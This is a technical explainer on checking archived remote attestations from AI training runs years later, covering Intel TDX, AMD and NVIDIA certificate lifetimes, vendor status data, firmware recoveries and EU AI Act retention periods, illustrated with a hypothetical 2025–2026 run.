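# Checking archived training attestations years later, after certificates expire and firmware is found flawed

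## What a training attestation proves and what a later examiner needs to check it

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party which software it is running. The computer hashes the software as it loads, and a key held in the hardware signs the result. Cloud customers mostly use attestation to decide, within seconds, whether to send secrets to a rented server. If a developer trains an AI model on a server that supports attestation, the signed statement can also include a fingerprint of the resulting model, and the developer can keep the statement as a record of where the model came from.

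Someone may want to check that record years later. The signature will not have changed, but the certificates that connect it to the chip maker will probably have expired, the maker may have taken down data that the check requires, and researchers may have found security flaws in the firmware.

### From a chip to a signed checkpoint

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. Older designs such as Intel's SGX isolate a single process. A confidential virtual machine isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both versions the processor encrypts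 each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which keeps the contents from the hypervisor, the host software that manages the virtual machines. Training also needs GPUs. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, and that mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of something that affects how the machine behaves, such as a firmware image or an operating system kernel. The hash is short whatever the size of the input, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes two sorts that matter for TDX. The value called MRTD covers the virtual machine's initial memory and does not change after launch. Runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) take in what happens later, for instance the hash of each program file the kernel opens.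 Software cannot overwrite such a register. It can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ d)

Here H is the hash function, d is the digest of the new item and ‖ joins two strings. The final value therefore depends on every item and on their order. The value alone doesn't reveal the items, so a checker also needs the log of items, applies the formula to each entry in order, and compares the result with the signed value. The evidence consists of the attestation and the logs needed to interpret it.

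*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the signature is made. The virtual machine obtains a report of its measurements from the TDX module, the Intel component that manages confidential virtual machines, and passes the report to a Quoting Enclave, a separate small TEE on the same host. The enclave signs it with an attestation key. The machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) has signed that attestation key, and Intel has issued a certificate for the PCK. Intel calls the signed result a quote and AMD calls its counterpart a report; both are attestations.

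Before signing, software inside the virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own choosing. This is where the model comes in. A checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of a model at some point in its training, may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but its hash fits easily. Imamura uses the field to hold the hash of a longer record, and notes that the construction works for any content, model weights included. A training program could build such a record as

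d = (hash of checkpoint, hash of training data, hash of configuration, step number)

and place H(d) in the field. Anyone who later holds d and the checkpoint can recompute both hashes and compare.

The signature shows that software with the listed measurements, running on a genuine processor, put those 64 bytes into the field. The processor does not check what the bytes mean. An examiner can conclude that they identify a freshly trained checkpoint only by reading the measured program and confirming that it hashes the weights it has just trained and leaves no way to substitute others. Imamura takes up a point that Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004, that a digest identifies a program but guarantees nothing about its behaviour.

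Schambach and colleagues describe such a gap. Many clouds manage their workloads with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The researchers are concerned with stolen secrets, but the same access would let an administrator swap the weights before the program hashes them. MRTD would not change, so the measured software itself has to block this access.

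An attestation also doesn't rule out other runs. Imamura observes that a developer can conduct many audits and publish only the favorable ones, and a developer can do the same with training runs.

### An ordinary check, step by step

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, an architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published in January 2023. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, issues endorsements, which are signed statements about the hardware. A reference value provider supplies the known-good measurements. The verifier appraises the evidence using the endorsements and reference values, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. One party can hold several roles. In a training run, the servers are the attesters, and Intel and NVIDIA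 are endorsers. NVIDIA also provides reference values for its drivers and firmware, and the developer provides those for the training program.

A verifier that receives a TDX attestation minutes after it was signed first checks the signature against the public attestation key. It then follows the certificate chain from the PCK certificate through an intermediate Intel certificate to Intel's root certificate, which it already has a trusted copy of. It also checks revocation lists to see whether the issuer withdrew any of these certificates before they expired.

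An attestation is also credible only if the machine's hardware, microcode and firmware work correctly. Together, these are called the trusted computing base (TCB). Intel regularly reissues a signed list called TCB Info, which gives a status for each patch level of a processor type, and the verifier looks up the attested machine's patch level in that list. Certificates, revocation lists and status data like this are collectively called collateral.

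The GPU needs a separate check, which Gu and colleagues reconstructed by intercepting the relevant functions in NVIDIA's software. The verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, and replaces the root certificate with a local copy because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It queries NVIDIA's online status service to check whether any certificate is no longer valid. The GPU's attestation contains 64 measurement records and identifiers for the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch the matching reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are vendor-signed files of reference values with their own certificate chains. It then compares each measurement with its reference value, and the check fails if any measurement doesn't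 match.

So the GPU check, in this form, depends on two online NVIDIA services. It also takes place inside the virtual machine, so an archive that holds only the CPU's attestation contains no GPU signature. A later examiner has to infer from the measured software that the GPU check took place and succeeded. Birkholz and colleagues describe a tidier pattern for what they call a composite device, in which each component produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects and forwards it.

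On the CPU side, the verifier compares MRTD and the replayed RTMR logs with reference values. If the source code is public and its build is reproducible, the verifier can compile the program and compute those values independently. If the program is proprietary, the verifier has to get them from the provider, which for a training program is the developer whose account is under examination. Imamura's threat model therefore treats the developer as a possible adversary who may supply forged or stale reference values.

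Last, the verifier applies an appraisal policy, a set of rules about which measurements and TCB statuses are acceptable. The policy may require a value to match exactly, fall within a range or belong to a set. Two verifiers with different policies can therefore reach opposite verdicts on identical evidence without either making a mistake. The verifier signs its result, and the relying party applies a second policy to it, for example by releasing a decryption key to a machine only if its result is clean.

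*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into steps that need platform-specific code (parsing the evidence and checking the endorsements) and steps that do not. An examiner in the 2030s will need working code for a format from the 2020s. The paper proposes bundling the verification code with the evidence, or identifying the code there. This is meant to spare verifiers from maintaining a plugin for every platform, but stored bundles would also help an examiner who can no longer find the old software. The paper explicitly assumes that nobody can manipulate the TEE into producing a valid attestation with false content. Every check described so far depends on this assumption, which a later discovery can prove false.

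### Why a check years later is a different task

A valid signature does not by itself show when the hardware made it. An attacker could record an attestation while a server is healthy, tamper with the server and then present the old recording. The common defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the attester must include in the signed statement. If the statement contains the right nonce, the hardware signed it after the verifier generated that nonce. Signed timestamps would also work, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected environment, where the host can alter it.

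Live verification requires two kinds of freshness. The measurements should still describe the machine, and the appraisal should use the latest endorsements, reference values and policy. The policy also sets an age limit, so a standard verifier that receives an archived attestation seven years later will reject it as stale, as its policy requires.

The examiner cannot fix this by requesting a new attestation with a fresh nonce. The servers will probably have been scrapped by then, and any that still work could attest only to their present state. The stored attestation may well contain a nonce, but someone else chose it, and how much it helps date the signature depends on how they chose it.

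A later examiner also has to establish whether a machine was in a certain state on some past day, whereas a live check establishes whether it is fit to receive a secret now. The later check therefore involves two dates that coincide in a live check. The evidence date is the interval within which the examiner can prove that the attestation was made. The knowledge date is the date of the security information used to judge it. An examiner can appraise an attestation from 2026 with the status data of 2026, or re-appraise it with everything known in 2033, and the two verdicts may differ.

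A failed check is also more serious for a past run, which can't be attested again. An operator whose server fails a live check can patch it and try again the same afternoon.

The developer could store only the verifier's signed result from 2026 and leave out the evidence. This resembles a live arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the attester obtains a result once and shows it to whoever asks. The stored result would record what the verifier concluded at the time, but a later examiner would have to rely on that verifier's honesty and competence. Without the evidence, the examiner also couldn't reappraise it in light of anything discovered since.

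### Who may ask, and for how long

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This duty does not apply yet, because in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

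For a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the ten-year period comes from other provisions. The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires the provider to document the model's training and testing process and to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 54* has required companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to keeping superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after the model is released on the market, and to protecting the records from unintended alteration.

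None of these provisions requires an attestation, but a developer who relies on one to support the documentation has a reason to keep it checkable for as long as the documentation is kept. People other than regulators might also need to check it, possibly after more than ten years. A court hearing a copyright claim might want to know which data went into a run, and accident investigators might want to establish which checkpoint they have.

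### The example run

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model from 3 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 on Intel TDX servers with NVIDIA GPUs. The CPUs are fully patched on the first day. The training program hashes the checkpoints it saves and places each hash in an attestation, which the developer archives. On 1 June 2033, a little over seven years after the run ended, an examiner receives the archive and the final checkpoint and has to decide whether that program produced that checkpoint on those machines. If the developer put the model on the market in mid-2026, about three years of the ten-year period remain.

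The case assumes more than the published tests cover. Gu and colleagues gave their virtual machine only one GPU because their H100 host did not support several in confidential mode. Confidential mode also slows computation. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200 and measured a throughput gap between confidential and ordinary operation that narrowed from 62.8% to 35.0% as batches grew. Those figures are for inference, and the slowdown for a large training run may be quite different.

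Five things may have gone wrong by June 2033. Certificates in the chain may have expired, so that standard software rejects signatures it accepted in 2026. Intel or NVIDIA may have withdrawn status data or reference files that the check needs. Someone may have stolen a signing key, or the vendor may have revoked one, and the examiner must then separate genuine attestations from possible forgeries. Researchers may have discovered a latent flaw, a weakness already present during the run that could have let an attacker tamper with the training or falsify the attestation. Finally, a hash function or signature algorithm may have become weak enough for an attacker to forge attestations that only the hardware could produce before.

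A stolen key, a latent flaw or a broken algorithm can be a reason to doubt the developer's account of the training run. How strong a reason depends largely on whether anyone could have exploited the weakness before the earliest date by which the examiner can prove that the attestation existed. An expired certificate or a missing file makes the attestation harder to check, but is no reason to doubt the developer's account.

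## When certificates and vendor status data run out

By June 2033, most of the dated objects that a verifier needs for the example run will have expired. The vendors' root certificates last for decades, but the certificates for individual processors last about seven years, and the status data lasts about a month or less. Vendors also take some of this material offline, and Intel is due to withdraw part of it less than a year after the run ended.

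### From the processor's certificate up to the root

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, with a start date and an end date. Each certificate in a chain is signed by the holder of the one above it, except the root certificate at the top, which is signed by its own holder.

Intel's certificate chain for an attestation has three levels. The lowest is the PCK certificate, which ties a key to one processor or server at one TCB level (Intel, 2020), so a server that moves to a new TCB level needs a new certificate. PCK certificates last about seven years. The sample in Intel's API documentation runs from 27 July 2020 to 27 July 2027. An intermediate authority signs the PCK certificate, either the Platform CA for servers with several processors or the Processor CA for servers with one. The intermediate authorities' certificates last about 15 years,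 and the root certificate lasts until the end of 2049.

TCB Info has a separate, shorter certificate chain. Intel signs TCB Info with a TCB Signing key, whose certificate lasts about seven years and comes directly from the root. Intel uses the same key to sign the published identity of the Quoting Enclave, which a verifier compares with the enclave that signed the attestation. The root and the two intermediate authorities each issue a revocation list. Each list has a next-update date, but Intel's specification sets no standard interval between updates.

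AMD's chain also has three levels. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives the root and intermediate certificates a lifetime of 25 years each. Product lines generally have their own pair, though some share one. The VCEK certificate at the bottom covers one chip at one TCB version and lasts seven years. AMD's server generates a new one for each request, so the seven years run from the request, and certificates for the same chip can have different expiry dates. Contributors to an IETF wiki requested one on 16 April 2025 and received a certificate valid from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032.

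Some cloud providers use a different AMD key that belongs to the provider, not to a single chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) gives the same lifetimes, seven years for the key's certificate and 25 years for the two certificates above it.

NVIDIA's documentation gives no lifetime for the five-certificate chain that identifies a GPU or for the certificates that sign GPU manifests. A developer can look up the chain's expiry date for a particular machine, because the verifier includes it in its results. Another IETF wiki page shows that the certificate that signs manifests for ConnectX-7, an NVIDIA network card, is valid for 15 years, from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039. The network card uses a different manifest format from the GPUs, so this is only a hint of how long the certificates that sign GPU manifests may last.

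NVIDIA's online status service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A verifier asks about one certificate and receives a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is dated 11 September 2024 and gives its next update as 24 hours later. The key that signed this reply had a three-year certificate, which expired on 31 October 2026.

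The last column of the table assumes that each object was in use during the example run. The AMD rows apply to a similar run on AMD servers.

| Vendor | Object | Lifetime | State on 1 June 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Root certificate | Until 31 December 2049 | Valid |
| Intel | Intermediate certificate (Platform or Processor CA) | About 15 years | Depends on issue date |
| Intel | TCB Signing certificate | About 7 years | Expired |
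| Intel | PCK certificate | About 7 years | Expired |
| Intel | TCB Info and Quoting Enclave identity | 30 days in the samples | Expired |
| Intel | Revocation lists | Next-update date, no standard interval | Past next update |
| AMD | Root certificate (ARK) | 25 years | Valid |
| AMD | Intermediate certificate (ASK) | 25 years | Valid |
| AMD | VCEK certificate | 7 years from request | Expired |
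| AMD | Revocation list | Not stated | Probably past next update |
| NVIDIA | GPU device chain | Not stated | Unknown |
| NVIDIA | Certificate that signs manifests | 15 years for the ConnectX-7 network card, not stated for GPUs | Unknown for GPUs |
| NVIDIA | OCSP reply | 24 hours in the sample | Expired |
| NVIDIA | OCSP signer's certificate | 3 years in the sample | Expired |

The run ended on 27 February 2026. Even a PCK certificate that Intel issued that day would expire around the end of February 2033, three months before the examiner receives the archive.

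On Intel's support forum, Kimura pointed out in *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025* that the signing certificate then in use ran from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025, and asked whether Intel would replace it in time. A moderator replied that Intel had issued a new one that day. If the replacement also lasts seven years, it will expire in 2032. If Intel's intermediate certificates also date from May 2018, their 15-year terms will end in May 2033, just before the examiner starts work.

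### What an expiry date means for an old signature

A signature check uses only the signed data, the signature and the public key, so a signature that verified in 2026 will still verify in 2033. Standard software rejects the old attestation because it separately compares each certificate's expiry date with the current time.

All three vendors use X.509 certificates. Under the internet standard for X.509, the issuer undertakes to maintain information about a certificate's status for its validity period. The issuer may drop a revoked certificate from its revocation list once the certificate has appeared on one regular list issued after it expired. So if a PCK certificate that expired in 2032 isn't on Intel's revocation list of June 2033, the examiner can't conclude that Intel never revoked it. A list from shortly before the expiry date would be much better evidence, if someone kept a copy.

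Intel sets the expiry date when it issues the certificate, so expiry is not evidence that the key has leaked. A processor whose PCK certificate expires in 2032 can still produce signatures that match the certificate after that date, so a correct signature may have been made after expiry. Signature standards define different validity models, which determine whether a signature made while the certificate was valid still counts as valid after the certificate expires.

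Status data carries a next-update date, which Intel defines for TCB Info as the time by which it will issue the next edition. A sample in Intel's documentation was issued on 13 April 2022, with a next update on 13 May. From 14 May, a verifier could no longer assume that the sample was the latest edition, though its content had not become false. For a related file, the list of TCB Info numbers, Intel warns that the next-update date does not guarantee validity until then, because it may change the list at any time. Status data can therefore be out of date before its next-update date.

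To appraise an attestation from 10 December 2025 against that day's status data, an examiner needs a TCB Info file that was current then. If the file lasts the usual 30 days, its next-update date will have passed by early 2026. Software that rejects every expired object would then reject this file.

### How verifiers treat expired objects

NVIDIA's verifier returns an error if any certificate in the device chain or the manifest chains has expired. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends a newer driver or VBIOS if the expired certificate belongs to a manifest, and a replacement device if it belongs to the GPU. Neither remedy helps an examiner, who needs to check the driver and GPU that the developer used in 2026.

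If the developer stored the verifier's results, their format determines how much the examiner can learn from a failure. In version 2.0 of the format, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents, a single true-or-false field records whether the certificate chain is valid, belongs to NVIDIA, and contains no expired or revoked certificates, so "false" could mean a routine expiry or a revoked key. Version 3.0 gives the status as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, along with the expiry date and the reason for any revocation.

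Setting the computer's clock back to 2026 would get an examiner past the expiry dates but not past the OCSP check. NVIDIA's verifier sends a nonce with each OCSP request and checks that the reply contains it, and a reply from 2026 can't contain a nonce generated in 2033. The examiner would need software that accepts a stored reply and judges it by the date on the reply.

AMD's specification offers indirect evidence that verifiers apply certificate dates literally. AMD sets the start date of every VCEK certificate one day early so that a customer whose clock runs slightly behind won't reject a new certificate as not yet valid.

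Kimura described a case where two dates conflict in Intel's TCB Info, which lasts about 30 days. A file issued on 10 May 2025 would have been due for an update in June, but the certificate behind its signature was due to expire on 21 May. Kimura asked which date a verifier should use, and the thread ends without an answer. A cautious verifier would use the earlier one. The question affects a live service for only a few weeks every seven years, but anyone writing rules for checking archives has to settle it, because both dates will have passed by 2033.

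### Intel's 410 rule and the deadline of February 2027

Intel gives TCB Info a number, which goes up when Intel changes the content after a TCB recovery, its process of fixing flaws and marking unpatched machines as out of date. At any moment two numbers matter. The "early" number, N, is the newest and commonly becomes available on the day Intel discloses the flaws. The "standard" number, M, is the one the service returns by default, and a new number commonly becomes standard 12 months after disclosure. The gap gives operators time to install the fixes. According to Intel's documentation, a request for number n has one of three results:

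- If n is at least M and at most N, the service returns the TCB Info with that number.
- If n is greater than N, the service returns the error "404 Not Found", because the number does not exist yet.
- If n is less than M, the service returns "410 Gone", the web's standard code for something that a server no longer offers.

The same rule covers the Quoting Enclave's identity.

The example run began under number 20. Number 21 followed on 10 February 2026, 17 days before the run ended, and should become standard twelve months later, on 10 February 2027. M will then be 21, and the service will return "410 Gone" to requests for number 20 because it is below M. The developer thus has until 9 February 2027 to download the TCB Info that applied for most of the run. The examiner, who will arrive more than six years later, will be too late to download it.

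The expected date is not guaranteed. Intel describes the 12-month interval as common practice and says only that it will try to email registered users if it plans to deviate from it, so a developer would be unwise to wait until the last week. Number 21 will also disappear when number 22 becomes standard.

A copy downloaded in January 2027 is still useful, though not quite the same as one from the run. The service accepts a number but not a date, so it returns the latest edition of number 20, issued in late 2026 or January 2027. Because Intel raises the number when it changes the content, the statuses in that edition should match those of December 2025. But the file alone would not show that the developer had checked those statuses during the run.

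PCK certificates can become unavailable too. Intel's service returns a 404 error if the requested TCB level is below the minimum it supports, and a request for all of a server's certificates covers only the levels in the current TCB Info. For servers with several processors, which include most large GPU servers, getting a certificate again also depends on how the operator registered the server, because Intel needs the server's root keys to derive the public key in the certificate. If the operator registered the server with Intel directly, Intel stores those keys and can issue a certificate again later. If the operator used the indirect method, Intel discards the keys as soon as it derives the PCK, and a later request must include the Platform Manifest, the server's registration file. The CachedKeys flag in the PCK certificate records which method applies. Once the operator has scrapped an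 indirectly registered server, nobody can obtain its certificate again unless someone kept the manifest.

### What AMD and NVIDIA keep available

AMD generates VCEK certificates on request, which is useful for archives. A request identifies the chip and its firmware patch levels, and AMD's service accepts old patch levels as well as current ones. An examiner who finds an expired certificate in 2033, or none at all, could therefore request a new one for the same key, provided that AMD still runs the service for that product line. The new certificate would confirm that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip with the stated firmware. However, its start date would be in 2033, seven years after the signature, so a verifier that checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing would reject it. The examiner would have to explain why a certificate issued later is good evidence about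 a key that has not changed.

AMD issues certificates for the provider-specific key to the cloud provider. A customer who has lost one needs the provider's help, but the provider may have left the business or retired the product by 2033.

AMD's specification doesn't set how long the company will keep the service running for an old product, and NVIDIA's service documentation doesn't set how long manifests will stay available. In April 2025 the manifest service had a public list of all its files, including those for several kinds of hardware, so a developer could check whether a given driver's manifest was still there. But according to the pages on manifest naming in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the interfaces may change before general release, so a program that fetches a manifest correctly in 2026 may not work in 2033 even if the file survives.

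The lower part of a device chain may be even harder to recover. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-9 network card generates some of its certificates each time it starts and holds them in volatile memory, so they are lost when the power goes off. NVIDIA's GPUs may work differently, but two of their certificates come from the GPU itself, and once that GPU is gone, no download service is an obvious substitute for it.

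NVIDIA has also changed how its verification service treats evidence. It marks the manifests of pre-release drivers with a revocation status called "certificate hold". Its remote verifier accepted these manifests until December 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, it has since rejected them unless the user opts in. An attestation from a server with a pre-release driver could therefore pass before the change and fail after it, even if the server and manifest stayed the same.

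Access has also become more restricted. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an API key, a secret code linked to a user's account, for its manifest service, OCSP service and remote verifier, which had all been open until then. The notice is not entirely consistent, since it also describes requests without a key as slowed rather than refused. One key works for all three services, and NVIDIA offers both a free tier and a commercial licence. Free-tier customers may use the services internally for testing, development and research, but not in production.

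Intel is less restrictive and, according to its *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, requires a key only for requests that return PCK certificates. A court's expert or a regulator could register with both companies, but would need an account, acceptable licence terms and a working service from each on the day of the examination. If the developer saved the files in 2026, the expert needs none of these to read them.

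## How a firmware fix changes the verdict on earlier attestations

A developer can plan for a certificate's expiry years ahead, but firmware fixes have no such schedule. When Intel discloses a flaw and publishes new TCB Info, a server that had the best possible status can be out of date the same day. The change also affects old attestations, because anyone who checks one against the new TCB Info gets the new status. In an advisory about a medium-severity flaw in the TDX module, Intel warned customers that the recovery would change attestation responses.

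### Security version numbers

Each component of the TCB has a security version number (SVN). *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a forum post by Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel, describes the SVN as representing the component's "security worthiness". It is separate from the release number, and Intel may raise it when a release fixes a security problem. For microcode, the processor's updatable internal instructions, the SVN also prevents rollback, because the processor won't load an update with a lower SVN than the current one.

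A verifier gets a TDX machine's SVNs from two places. The PCK certificate contains 16 for microcode and firmware, plus one for the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), the Intel software that signs with the PCK. The attestation contains another 16 for TDX, including one for the TDX module. So an archive without the PCK certificate lacks about half of the SVNs and the link to Intel's root.

The verifier reads the processor type from the PCK certificate and opens the TCB Info for that type, which lists TCB levels in descending order. Starting at the top, it compares the machine's SVNs with those of the level, one by one. If every number is equal or higher, the search stops and the machine gets that level's status. If any number is lower, the verifier moves down to the next level. With p_j for the machine's SVN for component j, and L_ij for the one that level i requires:

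status = status of level k, where k is the smallest i such that p_j ≥ L_ij for every j

If no level matches, Intel doesn't support the machine's TCB level. For newer generations of the TDX module, the verifier does another search that compares only the module's SVN. The Quoting Enclave has its own list.

One outdated component is enough to change the result. In the sample TCB Info in Intel's documentation, the two levels differ only in the minimum PCE version, which is 11 for the first and 5 for the second. A machine with PCE version 10 and everything else current fails the first level and matches the second, so it gets the status OutOfDate and a date of 4 January 2018. The date makes the machine look years behind, though it may lack only one update.

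The sample list for the SGX version of the Quoting Enclave is simpler because it involves only one number:

| Enclave's SVN | Status | TCB date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | UpToDate | 10 November 2021 |
| 5 | OutOfDate | 11 November 2020 |
| 4 | OutOfDate | 13 November 2019 |
| 2 | OutOfDate | 15 May 2019 |
| 1 | OutOfDate | 15 August 2018 |

An enclave matches the first row whose SVN is no higher than its own. An enclave with SVN 6 or 7 matches the first row and is UpToDate. One with SVN 5 is too low for the first row but matches the second, so it is OutOfDate. SVN 3 has no row of its own, so an enclave with that SVN matches the row for 2.

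Before Intel added the row for 6, the row for 5 was presumably at the top, with the status UpToDate. An attestation signed then will always contain the number 5, but its verdict changed because Intel added a row above the one for 5.

### What the status and the date mean

TCB Info has more statuses than the two in the sample. SWHardeningNeeded means the platform is up to date but the attested software may need its own protections, and ConfigurationNeeded means the platform's settings may need changing. The two can occur together, and an outdated platform may also need configuration. Intel describes a platform with the worst status, Revoked, as "not trustworthy."

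An examiner can use the TCB date to judge roughly how recent the machine's fixes are. If Intel has published an advisory after that date and attestation enforces the fix, the status can't be UpToDate. The date describes the TCB level and doesn't show when the hardware signed the attestation, though someone reading an old record could easily mistake it for the signing date.

Intel "enforces" a fix, in the sense used here, if attestation can detect whether a machine has the fix and gives a different result when it is missing. A fix that attestation cannot detect never changes the status, however serious the flaw. Intel lets relying parties accept an outdated machine, for example when it lacks only fixes for very minor flaws.

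A level that isn't UpToDate can also come with a list of advisories that explain the status, but these lists are less reliable than the statuses. From number 18 to number 20, Intel's verification library could leave out advisories about the TDX module, though the status and date were correct. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* points to a fix in a release from late in the fourth quarter of 2025, after the example run had begun. In a further advisory in August 2026, Intel (2026) reported that the library could return too little detail for a customer to check a platform's security. A developer who stored only the library's output during the run may therefore have an incomplete list of known flaws. An examiner who has the attestation, the PCK certificate and the TCB Info can repeat the search with corrected software.

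### The numbered recoveries

Intel calls the number in each TCB Info the TCB evaluation data number, or the TCB-R counter in its notices to customers. It raises the number at the same time across processor types and enclave identities, so number 20 refers to the same recovery on every machine it covers.

The gap between a number's early and standard releases is now 12 months. Valid versions were once at most six weeks apart, according to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post for the security company Fortanix. For the recovery of 12 March 2024, Intel kept the outdated TCB Info valid for up to six months after disclosure, and in November 2024 it extended this to 12 months. With a gap that long, further recoveries can fall between the early and the standard release. According to Scott_R_Intel, this is why Intel added the option to request TCB Info by number. Without it, a customer whose servers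 were at an intermediate level could get only the newest file or the oldest.

| Number | Early release | Standard release | Days since previous early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 March 2024 | Up to about 6 months later | |
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 245 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | 182 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 91 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 182 |

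The dates for recoveries 19 to 21 come from Intel's current list, and those for recovery 18 come from an older edition of Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Intel labels recovery 17 only "Feb 2024", but it appears to be the one Beekman dates to 12 March.

The four intervals add up to 700 days, an average of 175. If a run as long as the example, 116 days, had started on a random day between number 17 and number 21, the chance of a new number appearing before it ended would have been about 63%. A new number would have appeared during any run that started in the last 116 days of an interval, or at any point in an interval shorter than that, which gives (116 + 116 + 91 + 116) / 700 ≈ 0.63. Two new numbers could have appeared during a run that began in late April or early May 2025.

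Not every recovery affects every processor. Among the processors with TDX, recovery number 19 affected only the Xeon 6 with E-cores, so it should not have changed the status of a fully patched server with a fourth- or fifth-generation Xeon. Without number 19, the chance of a recovery during a four-month training run falls to about 50%, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only four intervals.

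Intel's list of TCB recoveries ended with number 21 in June 2026. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) announced that it was planning another TCB recovery for a flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX, but gave no date or number. The same day, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the TDX module, in releases up to 1.5.28 for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 for Xeon 6 processors with P-cores. Number 21 requires releases 1.5.24 and 2.0.14, which are older and so have the same flaws. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another round of Intel and AMD advisories, which included critical flaws in TDX software.

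### The example run before and after 10 February 2026

Suppose the developer's servers have fifth-generation Xeons. On 3 November 2025 they have every fix that number 20 requires. On 10 February 2026 Intel publishes number 21 because of several flaws in the TDX module, including a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two operations) that could give a hostile hypervisor more privileges. Intel (2026) rated the advisory high severity. The servers now need release 1.5.24 of the module, and the operator installs it some days later.

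An attestation from 10 December 2025 is UpToDate under number 20 but OutOfDate under number 21, whose new first level requires a higher SVN than the module had. Attestations from after the patch are UpToDate under both numbers. Even if the operator had installed the new module on the day of the announcement, every attestation from the first 99 of the run's 116 days would be OutOfDate under number 21.

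The new status means that the servers lacked the fix in December, as expected, since Intel didn't announce it until February. It doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw. If Intel enforces the module fixes of August 2026 in a later recovery, attestations from the last days of the run, when the servers were patched, will also become OutOfDate, and no attestation from the run will be UpToDate under the newest number.

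### Replacing the TDX module while training continues

An operator can install some fixes without shutting down the virtual machines. Number 21 required only a new TDX module, and a hypervisor that supports a feature called TDPRESERVING can replace the module at runtime. The hypervisor briefly pauses the confidential virtual machines, and the old module hands over the data used to manage them. An Intel loader checks and installs the new module, which takes over that data, and the virtual machines resume. Their memory stays encrypted throughout. Intel says the new module is then attestable, so a verifier can recognise it in later attestations.

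If the hypervisor lacks the feature, the server needs a warm reset (a restart without cutting the power). This shuts down its virtual machines, so the training program has to resume from a checkpoint in a new one.

The recovery before it was more disruptive. For fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, number 20 included a microcode fix that counts in attestation only if the server loads it from its BIOS, the start-up firmware on the mainboard. A developer training in August 2025 would therefore have had to restart every server or accept that the rest of the run would be OutOfDate under number 20.

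Replacing the module at runtime is convenient for training, but a clean attestation afterwards doesn't tell the examiner whether the host had already exploited the flaw. The virtual machine that signs a clean attestation on 20 February started in November and ran on the flawed module for three months. If the host had used the flaw in January to change the program's memory, the new module would have taken over the changed memory. The clean status in February applies only to the module in place at that time, and the examiner can't extend it to the weeks before.

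### Several TCB Infos are valid on the same day

On 10 December 2025, Intel's service returned files numbered 18 by default, 19 on request, and 20 to anyone who asked for the early release. From 10 February 2026, it offered files with four different numbers. All these files had Intel's signature and a next-update date in the future.

An archivist could therefore choose the most lenient file. In December 2025, a server with the fixes of November 2024 but not those of August 2025 would have been UpToDate under number 18 and OutOfDate under number 20. A developer who stored only the file for number 18 would have a signed, current document supporting the better verdict. Beekman describes the same problem for cloud customers, whose provider could delay security updates for 12 months after disclosure without their being able to notice.

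The choice can be an innocent one, because a verifier requests the standard release by default. A developer who never thought about it would have received number 17 in the first days of the run and number 18 from 12 November. Intel even describes how to get a longer grace period by downloading the old status data the day before the new data appears. A stored result of just "UpToDate" could have come from any of these files.

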